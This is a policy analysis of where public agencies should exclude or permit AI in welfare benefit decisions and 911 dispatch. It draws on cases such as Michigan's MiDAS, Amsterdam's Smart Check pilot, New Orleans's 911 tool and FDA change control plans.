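Michigan's unemployment agency had made similar mistakes a little earlier with MiDAS, a fraud system that was wrong in over 90% of the cases it flagged. The state falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, which a federal appeals court decided in 2019, claimants alleged that the software spread their earnings over weeks in which they had not worked, sent them questionnaires, and automatically found them guilty if they did not answer in time. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking.

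In Michigan, too, the harm came from averaging income and from acting on claimants' silence, but the state also accused claimants of fraud. Fraud means misleading the agency on purpose, and a mismatch between two records can't show that. Software should therefore be barred from making or recommending a finding of fraud, so that an official has to reach the claimant and hear her explanation first.

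Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid. The state then let a formula set the hours from the answers to an assessment, and many people with severe disabilities lost care although their condition had not improved. A lawsuit revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people and lowered the hours of most of them. In Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that blocked the formula. The claimants had argued that the state changed the method without proper public notice, and the court accepted that losing care could harm them irreparably.

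The state had a reasonable motive, since two nurses might give similar patients different hours. But a formula can even out such differences without cutting anyone's care. Even if software is barred from proposing reductions, the state can use it to find people who get fewer hours than similar patients, then send a nurse to see them.

### Risk scores in the Netherlands

Dutch tax officials used a machine-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to examine. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a model that adapted to experience without meaningful human oversight and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. Such a model's predictions can reinforce themselves, because it learns mostly from people it has already flagged.

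The affair became public in 2019. According to the Pulitzer Center, the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Excluding AI from choosing whom to investigate would have spared many of these parents the first accusation, but it would not have made the penalties less severe. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials had applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a family could lose its entire benefit for the year over a small error. Under that rule, human investigators who picked families at random would also have ruined some of them.

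In 2020, a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a system that combined government data to look for possible welfare fraud at the level of neighbourhoods, ruling that the law behind it violated the right to privacy. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) caution that the ruling is limited to the circumstances of that case. The ruling stresses transparency about the use of personal data and does not settle whether an agency may score claimants at all.

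Explaining the scores of Rotterdam's welfare model might have helped little. The city used the model, which had 315 features, to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine, and in 2019 it prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations. The city dropped it in 2021, and journalists at Lighthouse Reports later found that it was biased against migrants and single mothers. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) applied the hazard analysis method STPA to the whole process and found five kinds of hazard. Even ideal explanations could reasonably have reduced only two of them. The city did not tell people that a model had selected them, for example, and it investigated some of them repeatedly.

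In the national Algorithm Register, the city says that the algorithm does not process age, but Buszydlik and colleagues list age at investigation as the most important of the 315 features. The register entry may describe a later version, but a claimant who relied on it would still have misunderstood why the city was investigating her.

### Why the lesson covers simple rules too

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas formula mostly applied fixed rules, while the tax office's model and Rotterdam's model learned patterns from past cases. Fixed rules are much easier to inspect. Anyone who read Robodebt's rules could find the mistake in an afternoon, which isn't true of a model with 315 features.

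Yet for four years, being easy to inspect did not protect anybody. In both kinds of system, the agency acted on a guess and left claimants to disprove it, which often required records they no longer had. The Petrie-Flom Center article on government healthcare describes a more recent example, a successful class action against Tennessee's Medicaid programme that arose partly from its rule-based eligibility software. An exclusion that covered only machine learning would have left three of these five systems running.

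Some rules can be applied without a human. Software that ends a child's benefit on a set birthday, for example, applies the law to a verified fact. Robodebt instead estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, and treated the estimate as fact. For adverse decisions, agencies can exclude any software that infers, estimates or scores, and allow rules that apply a clear legal condition to something the agency has confirmed.

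### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history and tried to do better. A caseworker there screens every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

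Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model whose scores staff can trace to particular features. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

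The training data were weaker than the design because they came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the model could learn any prejudice that had shaped those investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that staff applied the label subjectively.

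#### Testing for bias

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. How biased the model looked depended on the measure:

| Measure for the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
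| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and better on the other three. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That choice is humane, but it doesn't give blameless people equal treatment. The table implies that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications were labeled worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would still have had a 28% chance of being flagged, and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

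By the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among applications not worth investigating. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and error. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and in an internal test the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction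 had made the model less fair to full-time parents.

#### Live results

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the applications that deserved a closer look. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

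The model flagged too many ordinary applicants because half the cases in its training data were suspect, and raising the threshold could have fixed that. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, though some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a gap of 22% would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them. If it did, the city had no direct comparison between the two.

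#### Why the city stopped

Project staff wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that he could hardly have justified a model with so much bias. The manager of the pilot conceded that the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating. With 1,600 applications, the city would have struggled to rule out discrimination even if the model had been fair. The attempt had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

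A council of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city to drop the plan in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better testing would not have answered this objection, because it was not only about accuracy. Better appeals might not have answered it either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal made benefit recipients only slightly more trusting of AI.

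Supporters of the model fairly complain that when Amsterdam switched it off, the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured but not corrected. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that the model had not matched human staff on accuracy. But caseworkers can be biased too, so an agency that bars risk scores should check their choices by the same measures and pick at least some cases at random.

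The pilot is better evidence than any of the scandals, because the people running it were careful. They consulted widely, published the design and tested for bias twice, but the results on old applications still did not predict what happened on new ones. The city still claims in its register entry, last changed in September 2025, that the model can judge applications better than staff.

### New pressure on American states

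Many American states now have a financial reason to use the kind of tool that Amsterdam abandoned. The federal government has always funded food aid, but under a 2025 law most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. At 15%, a state whose residents receive $2 billion a year in benefits would owe $300 million.

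Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought software that uses AI to look for problems in food aid cases. It would be reassuring to know what Michigan has learned from MiDAS, although a different agency ran that system. Florida plans to have AI review recipients, and Democratic lawmakers there have questioned the plan, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

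Catching errors is a worthwhile aim. The payment error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, and most errors are unintentional. In Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Plevin discusses an application process full of confusion and accidental mistakes. But the rate covers only households that receive food aid, so it doesn't rise when a state wrongly refuses a family. A state that tuned its software to this rate could lower it by demanding more documents from anyone whose case looked complicated, and some eligible people would give up.

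An agency can counter this by requiring the tool to check for underpayments as thoroughly as for overpayments, and by counting wrongful refusals separately. The agency should also correct errors without pausing payments. No state has published results that show whether these tools help or harm recipients.

The Medicaid work requirements that start in January 2027 create a similar choice. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026) is optimistic, and the optimism is justified for renewals. Software could search wage records for proof that a person works, or medical records for proof that she is exempt, and renew her coverage without asking her for anything. But a failed search shows only that those records contain no proof. Someone who cleans houses for cash or cares for a sick parent may meet the requirement without appearing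 in them. Ending her coverage because the search found nothing would repeat Michigan's mistake.

Britain's welfare department has gone further with risk scoring, using machine learning to choose which claims for advances on universal credit, its main benefit, to check for fraud. An internal analysis from February 2024, which the Guardian published that December, found statistically significant disparities between groups, including by age and nationality. The department defended the tool by saying that staff make the final decision. Amsterdam's procedure involved three staff members after a case was flagged, but the city still judged that a biased flag did harm.

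### Language models and benefit rules

Language models could help with a different problem, which is that few people know all the rules. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), Georgetown University's Beeck Center found that popular chatbots gave uneven answers about food aid and Medicaid, and that models that turned policy into computer code needed experts to guide and check them. Those models are now old, and today's would surely do better.

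A subtler fault, which more capable models will not remove, is that a chatbot can mislead people with an answer that is technically correct. Propel, a company whose app helps people manage food aid, has published test questions for language models and uses limits on savings as an example. Federal rules contain such a limit, but most states have waived it for most applicants. A chatbot that recites the federal rule may therefore persuade an eligible family not to apply. If the family never applies, no refusal or appeal appears in the agency's data.

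An agency should treat wrongly telling someone "you don't qualify" as a far more serious mistake than wrongly telling them "you might". It could forbid a public chatbot from telling people they are ineligible, and have it send them to the application form instead. A model that finds the relevant provision is useful to staff as long as the official reads the provision. Even a perfect reading of the rules can lead to a wrong decision if evidence is missing, such as a payslip that nobody uploaded.

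### Letting AI grant but never refuse

Given the asymmetry between wrong grants and wrong refusals, one compromise is for AI to approve claims when its confidence is high and pass the rest to people. Amsterdam has used a similar system for relief from municipal taxes since July 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. The tool, trained on past decisions, advises staff only to grant relief, and only when its confidence is very high. If staff follow the advice, the applicant doesn't have to send further papers. Staff assess all other requests in the usual way.

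The design gets money to people sooner and spares them paperwork, so more of them probably finish the application. The city accepts that some benefits will be granted wrongly and regards the loss as small. It has published no figures on speed, take-up or mistakes, so the case for the design still rests on reasoning.

Tax relief is an easy place to try letting AI grant claims, because a wrong grant costs the city a little and the resident nothing. A monthly benefit is less safe for the claimant if the agency can reclaim it, because a wrong grant can become a debt. Suppose AI grants 600 claims in one month, 2% of them wrongly, and each wrong grant pays $300 a month for a year before anybody notices. Twelve families would then owe $3,600 each, for money they asked for honestly and have already spent.

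The agency could promise not to reclaim money that its software granted in error, unless the claimant lied. In this example, the promise would cost it $43,200 for each month's grants. That seems a fair price for faster decisions, and the promise also gives the agency a reason to keep the software accurate. American states could find this harder to promise for food aid, because wrongful grants would also raise the error rate that determines how much they pay. At a minimum, an agency can hold off collecting a debt while the claimant disputes it, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed.

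#### Refusal by delay

The other weakness is that people whom the AI doesn't approve can end up waiting much longer for a decision. Suppose ten officials each decide 100 claims a month, and AI then takes over the 600 easiest of the 1,000. The remaining 400 take twice as long, so the office still needs eight officials. If it keeps only four because the software now handles most claims, they will decide 200 a month and the backlog will grow by 200. After six months 1,200 people will be waiting, and the next claimant will go without money for half a year, even though the AI has refused nobody.

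An AI tool that is most confident about tidy records will approve people with one employer and a fixed address, and pass over those with irregular work, recent moves or foreign documents. The agency needs a deadline for every claim the AI passes over, and enough staff to meet it. It could also pay a provisional benefit if it misses the deadline. It should compare waiting times between groups, much as a dispatch centre should measure how long unflagged callers wait.

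If the AI approves every claim it is sure about, the claims it leaves to officials may also look doubtful, and automation bias could lead officials to refuse them. Amsterdam has a partial remedy. Its tool sometimes withholds a positive recommendation, both to keep staff alert and to collect new training data. If an office did this for 10% of the 600 easy claims, 60 of the 460 claims on officials' desks (13%) would be ones the AI would otherwise have approved. That share is large enough to make officials hesitate before assuming that a claim without a recommendation is weak, but small enough that a missing recommendation is still informative.

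On balance, the proposal is worth adopting for benefits that depend on a few checkable facts, provided that the agency bears the cost of its own mistakes and keeps its staff. In US food aid, merit-system employees must certify each household, so the AI could only prepare the approval.

### Benefit steps to exclude

The evidence for these exclusions is stronger than the evidence for the dispatch exclusions, because most of them would have prevented harm that occurred. It shows that automation at these steps can fail badly on a large scale, but not how often, because inquiries are held only into systems that fail.

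| Step closed to AI | Main reason | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, cutting, suspending or ending a benefit, or recommending that an official do so | People can lose food, care or a home before an appeal succeeds | Strong that serious harm occurs: litigation in Arkansas and Tennessee |
| Using an estimate or a score as evidence of an overpayment | The claimant has to disprove a guess | Strong: courts and inquiries documented it in Australia |
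| Finding that someone committed fraud | Fraud depends on intent, which records rarely show | Strong: Michigan's system was usually wrong |
| Treating a missing reply, record or document as proof that someone doesn't qualify | The fault may lie with the post, the software or the records | Strong for simple rules; no published tests of newer AI |
| Choosing which individuals to investigate | Suspicion falls unevenly, and investigations do harm even when they find nothing | Moderate: several biased Dutch systems and one careful pilot that failed |
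| Starting to collect a debt, or continuing while the claimant disputes it | Payment comes before anyone has checked the debt | Strong that it did harm in Australia |

The exclusion on choosing whom to investigate is the most likely to change. An agency that found a model accurate and fair in a long silent run, with payments continuing throughout, would have a reasonable case for lifting it. Amsterdam's 1,600 applications fell far short of this. The exclusion on fraud findings should stay regardless of test results, because a person ought to answer for accusing someone of dishonesty.

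Excluding AI from the first step also means that officials cannot base a refusal on AI summaries or extracted figures. An official who intends to refuse a claim should read the original documents.

### Benefit steps to permit with conditions

| Step | Conditions | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Approving claims | The agency doesn't reclaim its own errors from honest claimants, and a person decides all other claims by a deadline | Weak: one similar tool in use, with no published results |
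| Finding proof that a Medicaid member works or is exempt | A match renews her cover; no match leads a person to contact her | None yet on outcomes |
| Looking for payment errors | The tool looks equally for underpayments, and payment continues during the check | None published |
| Proposing more hours of care | A nurse decides, and the tool never proposes a cut | Indirect: the Arkansas formula shows the danger of cuts |
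| Reading and summarising documents | The software reports anything it can't read, and officials open the originals before any adverse decision | Indirect: known failures in the processing of renewal forms |
| Finding policy for staff | It links to the current provision, and the official reads it | Weak: tests of older language models |

Checking for payment errors is similar to checking for fraud, so an agency could start using an error-checking tool to look for fraud without a new decision. The condition that payment continues limits the harm, but the agency should also keep the tool's output from fraud investigators. An official who suspects deceit while correcting an error can refer the case herself and give her reasons.

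### Benefit steps to permit

Benefit offices can use AI at little risk to claimants to remind them of deadlines, explain letters in plain language and help them fill in forms that they check before sending. For example, the European Commission does not class a tool as high-risk if it matches people with support services and fills in applications for them, as long as it does not evaluate whether they are eligible.

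Using AI to find people who miss out on benefits is even more promising. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. If such a tool wrongly flags someone, that person gets an unnecessary letter. The agency should word the letter as an invitation to apply, not a promise of benefits, and must not treat people who get no letter as ineligible.

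The same approach works for cases that the agency has already closed. Software could flag past refusals and terminations that look mistaken, such as a case that was closed while a renewal form was still unread. An official would review each one and either restore the benefit or leave the decision unchanged. Agencies that buy AI to find overpayments could also use it for this, with much the same data.

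## Writing the exclusion, building it in and changing it later

An exclusion is usable only if an auditor could describe an event that would breach it. An agency might adopt the policy "AI supports staff, who remain responsible", and Seattle's fire department defends its prompts in nearly those terms. This policy makes staff responsible, but it excludes only software that acts with no staff involved. It would still allow prompts to divert callers, or a fraud score that officials follow every time.

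### The parts of a usable clause

The table rewrites the vague clause for a dispatch centre and a benefit office:

| Part | Dispatch | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Referring a medical caller to a nurse or another service instead of sending an ambulance | Refusing, cutting, suspending or ending a benefit |
| People and cases | Every medical caller, including people who ring back or ring for someone else | Every applicant and recipient, including those with late or missing papers |
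| Direction barred | Away from an ambulance | Against the claimant |
| Outputs barred | Prompts, scores and codes that could favour a referral, and forecasts of free ambulances. Exceptions: cardiac arrest alerts, reminders of skipped questions, and transcripts or translations if the call-taker does not rely on the text alone | Recommendations, scores, summaries, extracted figures and failed record searches. Exception: a fixed rule that applies a clear legal condition to a confirmed fact |
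| Default route | The call-taker follows the ordinary protocol and sends an ambulance if it gives no clear answer | Existing payments continue, and an official decides new claims by a deadline after reading the original documents |
| Responsible officer | The medical director, with a named deputy on every shift | The head of eligibility |
| Log | Each output, the software version, who could see the output, and the call-taker's decision | The same, plus which original documents the official opened |
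| Review | Every year. The board opens the step only on evidence it specified in advance | The same |

The clause has to list the outputs the system may not produce as well as the direction in which it may not decide, such as refusal. *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes a system that approves the eligibility part of some simple visa applications but never refuses an application or recommends refusal. However, the system also sorts the remaining applications by complexity before officers see them. An officer who knows she has the complicated cases may read them more sceptically, and the ban on recommending refusal does not prevent this. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, IRCC does not have to complete an impact assessment for a tool that only sorts.

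The default route should leave a person no worse off than if the AI had never looked at her case. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) comes close to this with disability claims. SSA's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024) explains that a predictive model picks out claims that are very likely to succeed and easy to verify. An examiner then considers each one on a fast track. Under SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), the claim goes through the regular procedure if the examiner can't reach a fully favourable decision. An agency that copies this should also remove the fast-track label at that point, or the next examiner may wonder what was wrong with the claim.

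The responsible officer should be one person with the power to switch a tool off, because a committee cannot meet in the middle of the night. The officer should not be able to open a closed step to AI, and the vendor should not be able to do either.

A permission can also carry an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. An earlier version of SSA's rules let examiners decide fast-track claims without a medical consultant if the result was fully favourable, but only until 28 December 2018. An exclusion should instead continue by default, so that the step stays closed if the board misses its annual review.

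### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

The clauses above forbid AI in a named decision and don't restrict the rest of the agency's work. They apply to every product, including software that nobody thinks of as AI. But they allow any use the drafters failed to imagine. A clause from 2022 might have banned "risk scores" but not a chatbot that tells an official a claim looks odd.

The alternative is to list the few things a tool may do and forbid everything else, roughly as the FDA's rule on triage software does. A new feature is then forbidden until somebody approves it. The drawback is that harmless uses are delayed too, and if the delay is long enough, staff may start pasting case notes into a chatbot on their own phones.

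An agency can use both a short list of forbidden decisions and a list of permitted functions for each product. The forbidden list would apply to the whole agency and outlast any product. If the lists conflict, the ban should apply unless the board has written an exception.

### How New Orleans limits its 911 tool

New Orleans has the clearest published example of a permission list in dispatch. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, sets out the conditions in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). Its AI may answer a call only if someone has already reported a vehicle crash, OPCD has notified responders, every operator is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

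The AI then asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any reply except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If she says yes, the AI tells her OPCD knows about the crash. It asks her to stay on the line if she was involved or has more information, and says she may hang up otherwise. OPCD records and logs the call either way.

The design handles most errors well, because a caller the software misunderstands usually reaches a person. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, warns that speech recognition can fail on strong accents. If the software misrecognizes a caller's "yes", she waits for an operator, as she would have without the AI. A caller who stays silent also returns to the queue, which protects someone who is choking or hiding.

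The benefit seems considerable. OPCD's director, Karl Fasold, estimates that the tool saves at least two hours of call-takers' time a day at a centre about 40% short of full staffing, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*.

#### A different emergency near the crash

Suppose a man collapses in a flat 150 metres from a crash while every operator is busy. His wife rings 911, and the AI asks whether she is calling about the accident. She says no, or shouts his name, and returns to the queue. This takes a few seconds, but no operator was free to answer her anyway. However, OPCD does not specify whether she gets her old place back, and if she goes to the end of the queue, the AI has downgraded her call.

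A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. A driver might see a second crash around the corner and assume it is the one the AI means. A passer-by might say yes and hang up without mentioning that someone at the scene has chest pain, because the AI asked only about the crash. The risk depends partly on the size of the circle. A 200-metre radius covers nearly 13 hectares, which in a dense neighbourhood could include many households with emergencies of their own. An earlier news report put the radius at 100 metres, which would cover about 3 hectares.

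How often this happens is unknown. OPCD says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but it has published no results. If each duplicate call takes a minute, two hours a day is 120 calls, or about 44,000 a year. If one in 2,000 of those callers hung up without reporting a different emergency, that would be about 22 people a year.

When a driver rammed a crowd on Bourbon Street in a terrorist attack, the AI tool answered the first two 911 calls and passed them to a human. Fasold told Government Technology that the incident was classified as a hit-and-run for roughly 20 seconds. The handover worked, and a person might well have chosen the same label at first. But under the published rule, the AI should not have answered the first calls about a new incident. The published accounts don't explain why it did, though there may have been another crash nearby, or the rule may have been different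 then.

#### Which version of the rule is in force

Those accounts differ on more than the radius. Government Technology says the AI answers anyone who calls from within 200 metres of a crash, and omits the condition that every operator is busy. That would be a much riskier tool, because callers would reach a machine even when an operator was free. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* confirms both conditions. At the launch, OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New* (2023) described a different trigger, a spike in calls about one incident. Some of these differences may be reporters' mistakes and others real changes to the rule, and a dated public version would show which are which.

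It would also settle what OPCD intends. Axios quotes Fasold as saying of AI handling 911 emergencies, "we're never going to take that chance". But in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold promises only to keep the tool off other 911 calls "until and unless we can ensure its functionality". This second commitment is conditional and needs a definition of "ensure".

Exempting New Orleans's tool from the ban on AI ending or merging emergency calls seems justified if three requirements are added to the published rule. First, callers would keep their place in the queue. Second, before telling callers they may hang up, the AI would ask whether anyone is hurt or needs other help, and would return them to the queue unless they clearly say no. Third, OPCD would call back a random sample of callers who hung up and publish the results.

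### Building the limit into the software

Where possible, the agency should build its limits into the software, as the Swedish researchers did with some of theirs.

The simplest control is to deny the tool permission to write to certain fields. The tool gets its own account, which can read a call record but can't change the priority, enter a referral or close the call. In a benefit office, it can't enter a refusal or a suspension. If the tool works through a call-taker's login, it can do everything she can, and the log won't show which actions were hers and which were the software's. Denying permission works whatever the model produces. Instructing a language model not to refer anyone is much weaker, because the model may misread the instruction or a caller's words may override it.

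A tool that is blocked from a field can still influence the person who fills it in. Barred outputs should go to a separate store that the decider's screen cannot access. The agency also has to look for indirect signs of those outputs, such as the order of a list, a colour, or a file that arrives in a particular inbox. The same store can supply the evidence for a silent run.

Scope checks should come before the model runs. For a tool that ranks waiting patients, a few lines of ordinary code could confirm that the patient is an adult and that a nurse has assessed her. Unless the code confirms both, the model does not run. Checking afterwards is riskier because somebody will be tempted to use the output. The model should not be used to check scope, since a model that gets a call wrong may also be wrong about whether the call is suitable.

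Robodebt used markers to keep vulnerable people out of its automated process, but lapsed markers no longer protected them. Software should therefore include someone only if it has current, positive confirmation that they are in scope, so that a missing or lapsed record keeps them out.

Whenever the tool fails, the case should follow the default route. If the model crashes, gives two conflicting answers or takes longer than a fixed time, the call stays in the human queue and the claimant's payment continues. This requires enough staff to take the extra work, but New Orleans's tool runs only when there are no staff to spare. Before buying a tool, an agency should know how long callers would wait if the tool failed at the busiest hour of the week.

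### Binding the vendor

Most agencies buy their software, so the vendor controls much of what the exclusion is meant to limit. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer a template. It is a working document rather than official policy, but many of its terms suit an exclusion:

- The buyer describes the intended purpose, and the vendor must also test for reasonably foreseeable misuse.
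- The system records events automatically, and the buyer can ask for access to the logs in real time.
- Staff can halt the system "in a safe state".
- If the vendor changes the system in a way that alters its purpose or affects its compliance, it must assess the system again.
- The buyer may audit the system once a year and after any such change, publish the conclusions, and list the system in a public register.

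The template needs some changes. Its definition of intended purpose refers to an annex about data, but the purpose is meant to be described in a different annex. The definition also includes the vendor's sales materials, so a brochure that promises "smarter diversion" could make the buyer's narrow purpose less clear. The buyer should add that its own exclusion prevails over anything the vendor publishes. It also has to define the safe state, because halting a dispatch tool is not safe if callers are lost when it stops. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the Commission's commentary for giving little help with applying the clauses.

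US federal guidance is more practical about testing. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to evaluate systems on their own data and to keep that data from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to the test. The memo encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails them. It also recommends deciding in advance what would lead an agency to stop using a system.

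The memo is weaker on new features, because agencies only "should consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds AI functions. Under the 2024 memo that it replaced, agencies were to require both notice and their own acceptance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Acceptance matters more for an exclusion, because a feature can go live before anyone reads the notice. The current memo also does not cover common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. An official could therefore summarise a claimant's file with a button in her office software without any procurement review having considered that use.

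Neither document binds a county call centre, but a county can copy the terms it likes. It should add at least two of its own:

1. The vendor delivers every new AI function switched off, and only the responsible officer can switch it on after written acceptance.
2. The vendor keeps the tested version available, with security fixes, for as long as the agency's permission depends on it.

A vendor that builds on another company's language model may be unable to promise that a version will stay available, because that company can retire the model. The agency can still buy the tool for drafting notes, but it should not rely on it for a step that needs years of evidence about one version.

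### Approving changes in advance

Freezing software forever would also do harm, since later versions are often better. The FDA faces the same problem with medical devices, where a significant change normally needs a new submission. Its answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes and the FDA approves them along with the device. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August. It keeps the three parts that the FDA had set out in the 2024 version:

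- The description of modifications lists each planned change and states whether people or software will carry it out.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

If a change is on the list and passes its tests, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If the change fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the 2024 version requires the maker to record the failure and abandon the change. If a maker departs from its plan, the device it markets is generally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it.

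In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff described a made-up device that highlights possible cancers during imaging with a drug. Its plan lets the maker speed up detection, provided that accuracy stays above a set level. The maker retrains the software, which becomes 20% faster and still meets the accuracy requirement, so the maker can release the update. Using the software with a different dose of the drug needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't include that change and it could affect safety.

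Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan may add a subgroup of the patients the device was already intended for, once the maker has enough data on them. According to a JD Supra summary of the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices, a plan generally should not expand the device's use to a new patient population.

In June 2026 the FDA wrote such plans into the definition of a device class. The order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), covers software that takes measurements from medical images. It codified a decision from February 2023, when the FDA authorised the first such device, Caption Health's software for estimating how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

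Makers in this class must document their planned changes and the methods for testing them, and assess the risks of each change. One risk on the FDA's list is that users misuse the device because they misunderstand an approved change. The label must therefore state that the device has a change plan, describe the changes made so far and the device's current performance, include a version history, and explain how users will learn of updates. The order cites no evidence on whether clinicians read this information.

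### A change plan for a public agency

A call centre or benefit office can borrow the structure, but it has no regulator like the FDA to approve the plan. If the vendor writes the plan and an enthusiastic project manager signs it, the plan will permit whatever the vendor already intended to do. The board that set the exclusion should approve the plan, with advice from someone who has no stake in the product.

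| Change | In the plan? | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| A security fix that leaves the model alone | Yes | The tool gives the same answers on a fixed set of test cases |
| A new model for a step the agency already permits, such as transcription | Yes | The new model passes a replay and paired test cases, in every group large enough to measure |
| A new model for a step the board opened on evidence from a silent run | Yes | The new model runs silently until it meets the board's limit |
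| Adding a group the agency had left out for lack of cases | Yes, if the plan names the group and the number of cases | The tool passes on that group's own cases |
| A new decision, a new direction or more serious cases | No | The board considers a new proposal |
| Continuous learning from live cases | No | The board considers a new proposal |

Seattle has said it wants to extend its prompts to more serious calls. That change would fall under the fifth row, no matter how well the prompts had performed on minor ones.

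The last row sets a stricter rule than the FDA, which will consider automatic updates within fixed boundaries. Because of the selective labels problem, a dispatch tool that learned from live cases could assign steadily higher confidence to its predictions about the callers it has the least data on.

Each new version should be compared with both the version in use and the version the board first approved. The FDA's 2024 guidance includes both comparisons. Without the second, small declines can add up. If a tool misses 1% of the relevant cases and each update may be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, five updates could each pass and leave the tool missing 2%, twice the rate the board accepted.

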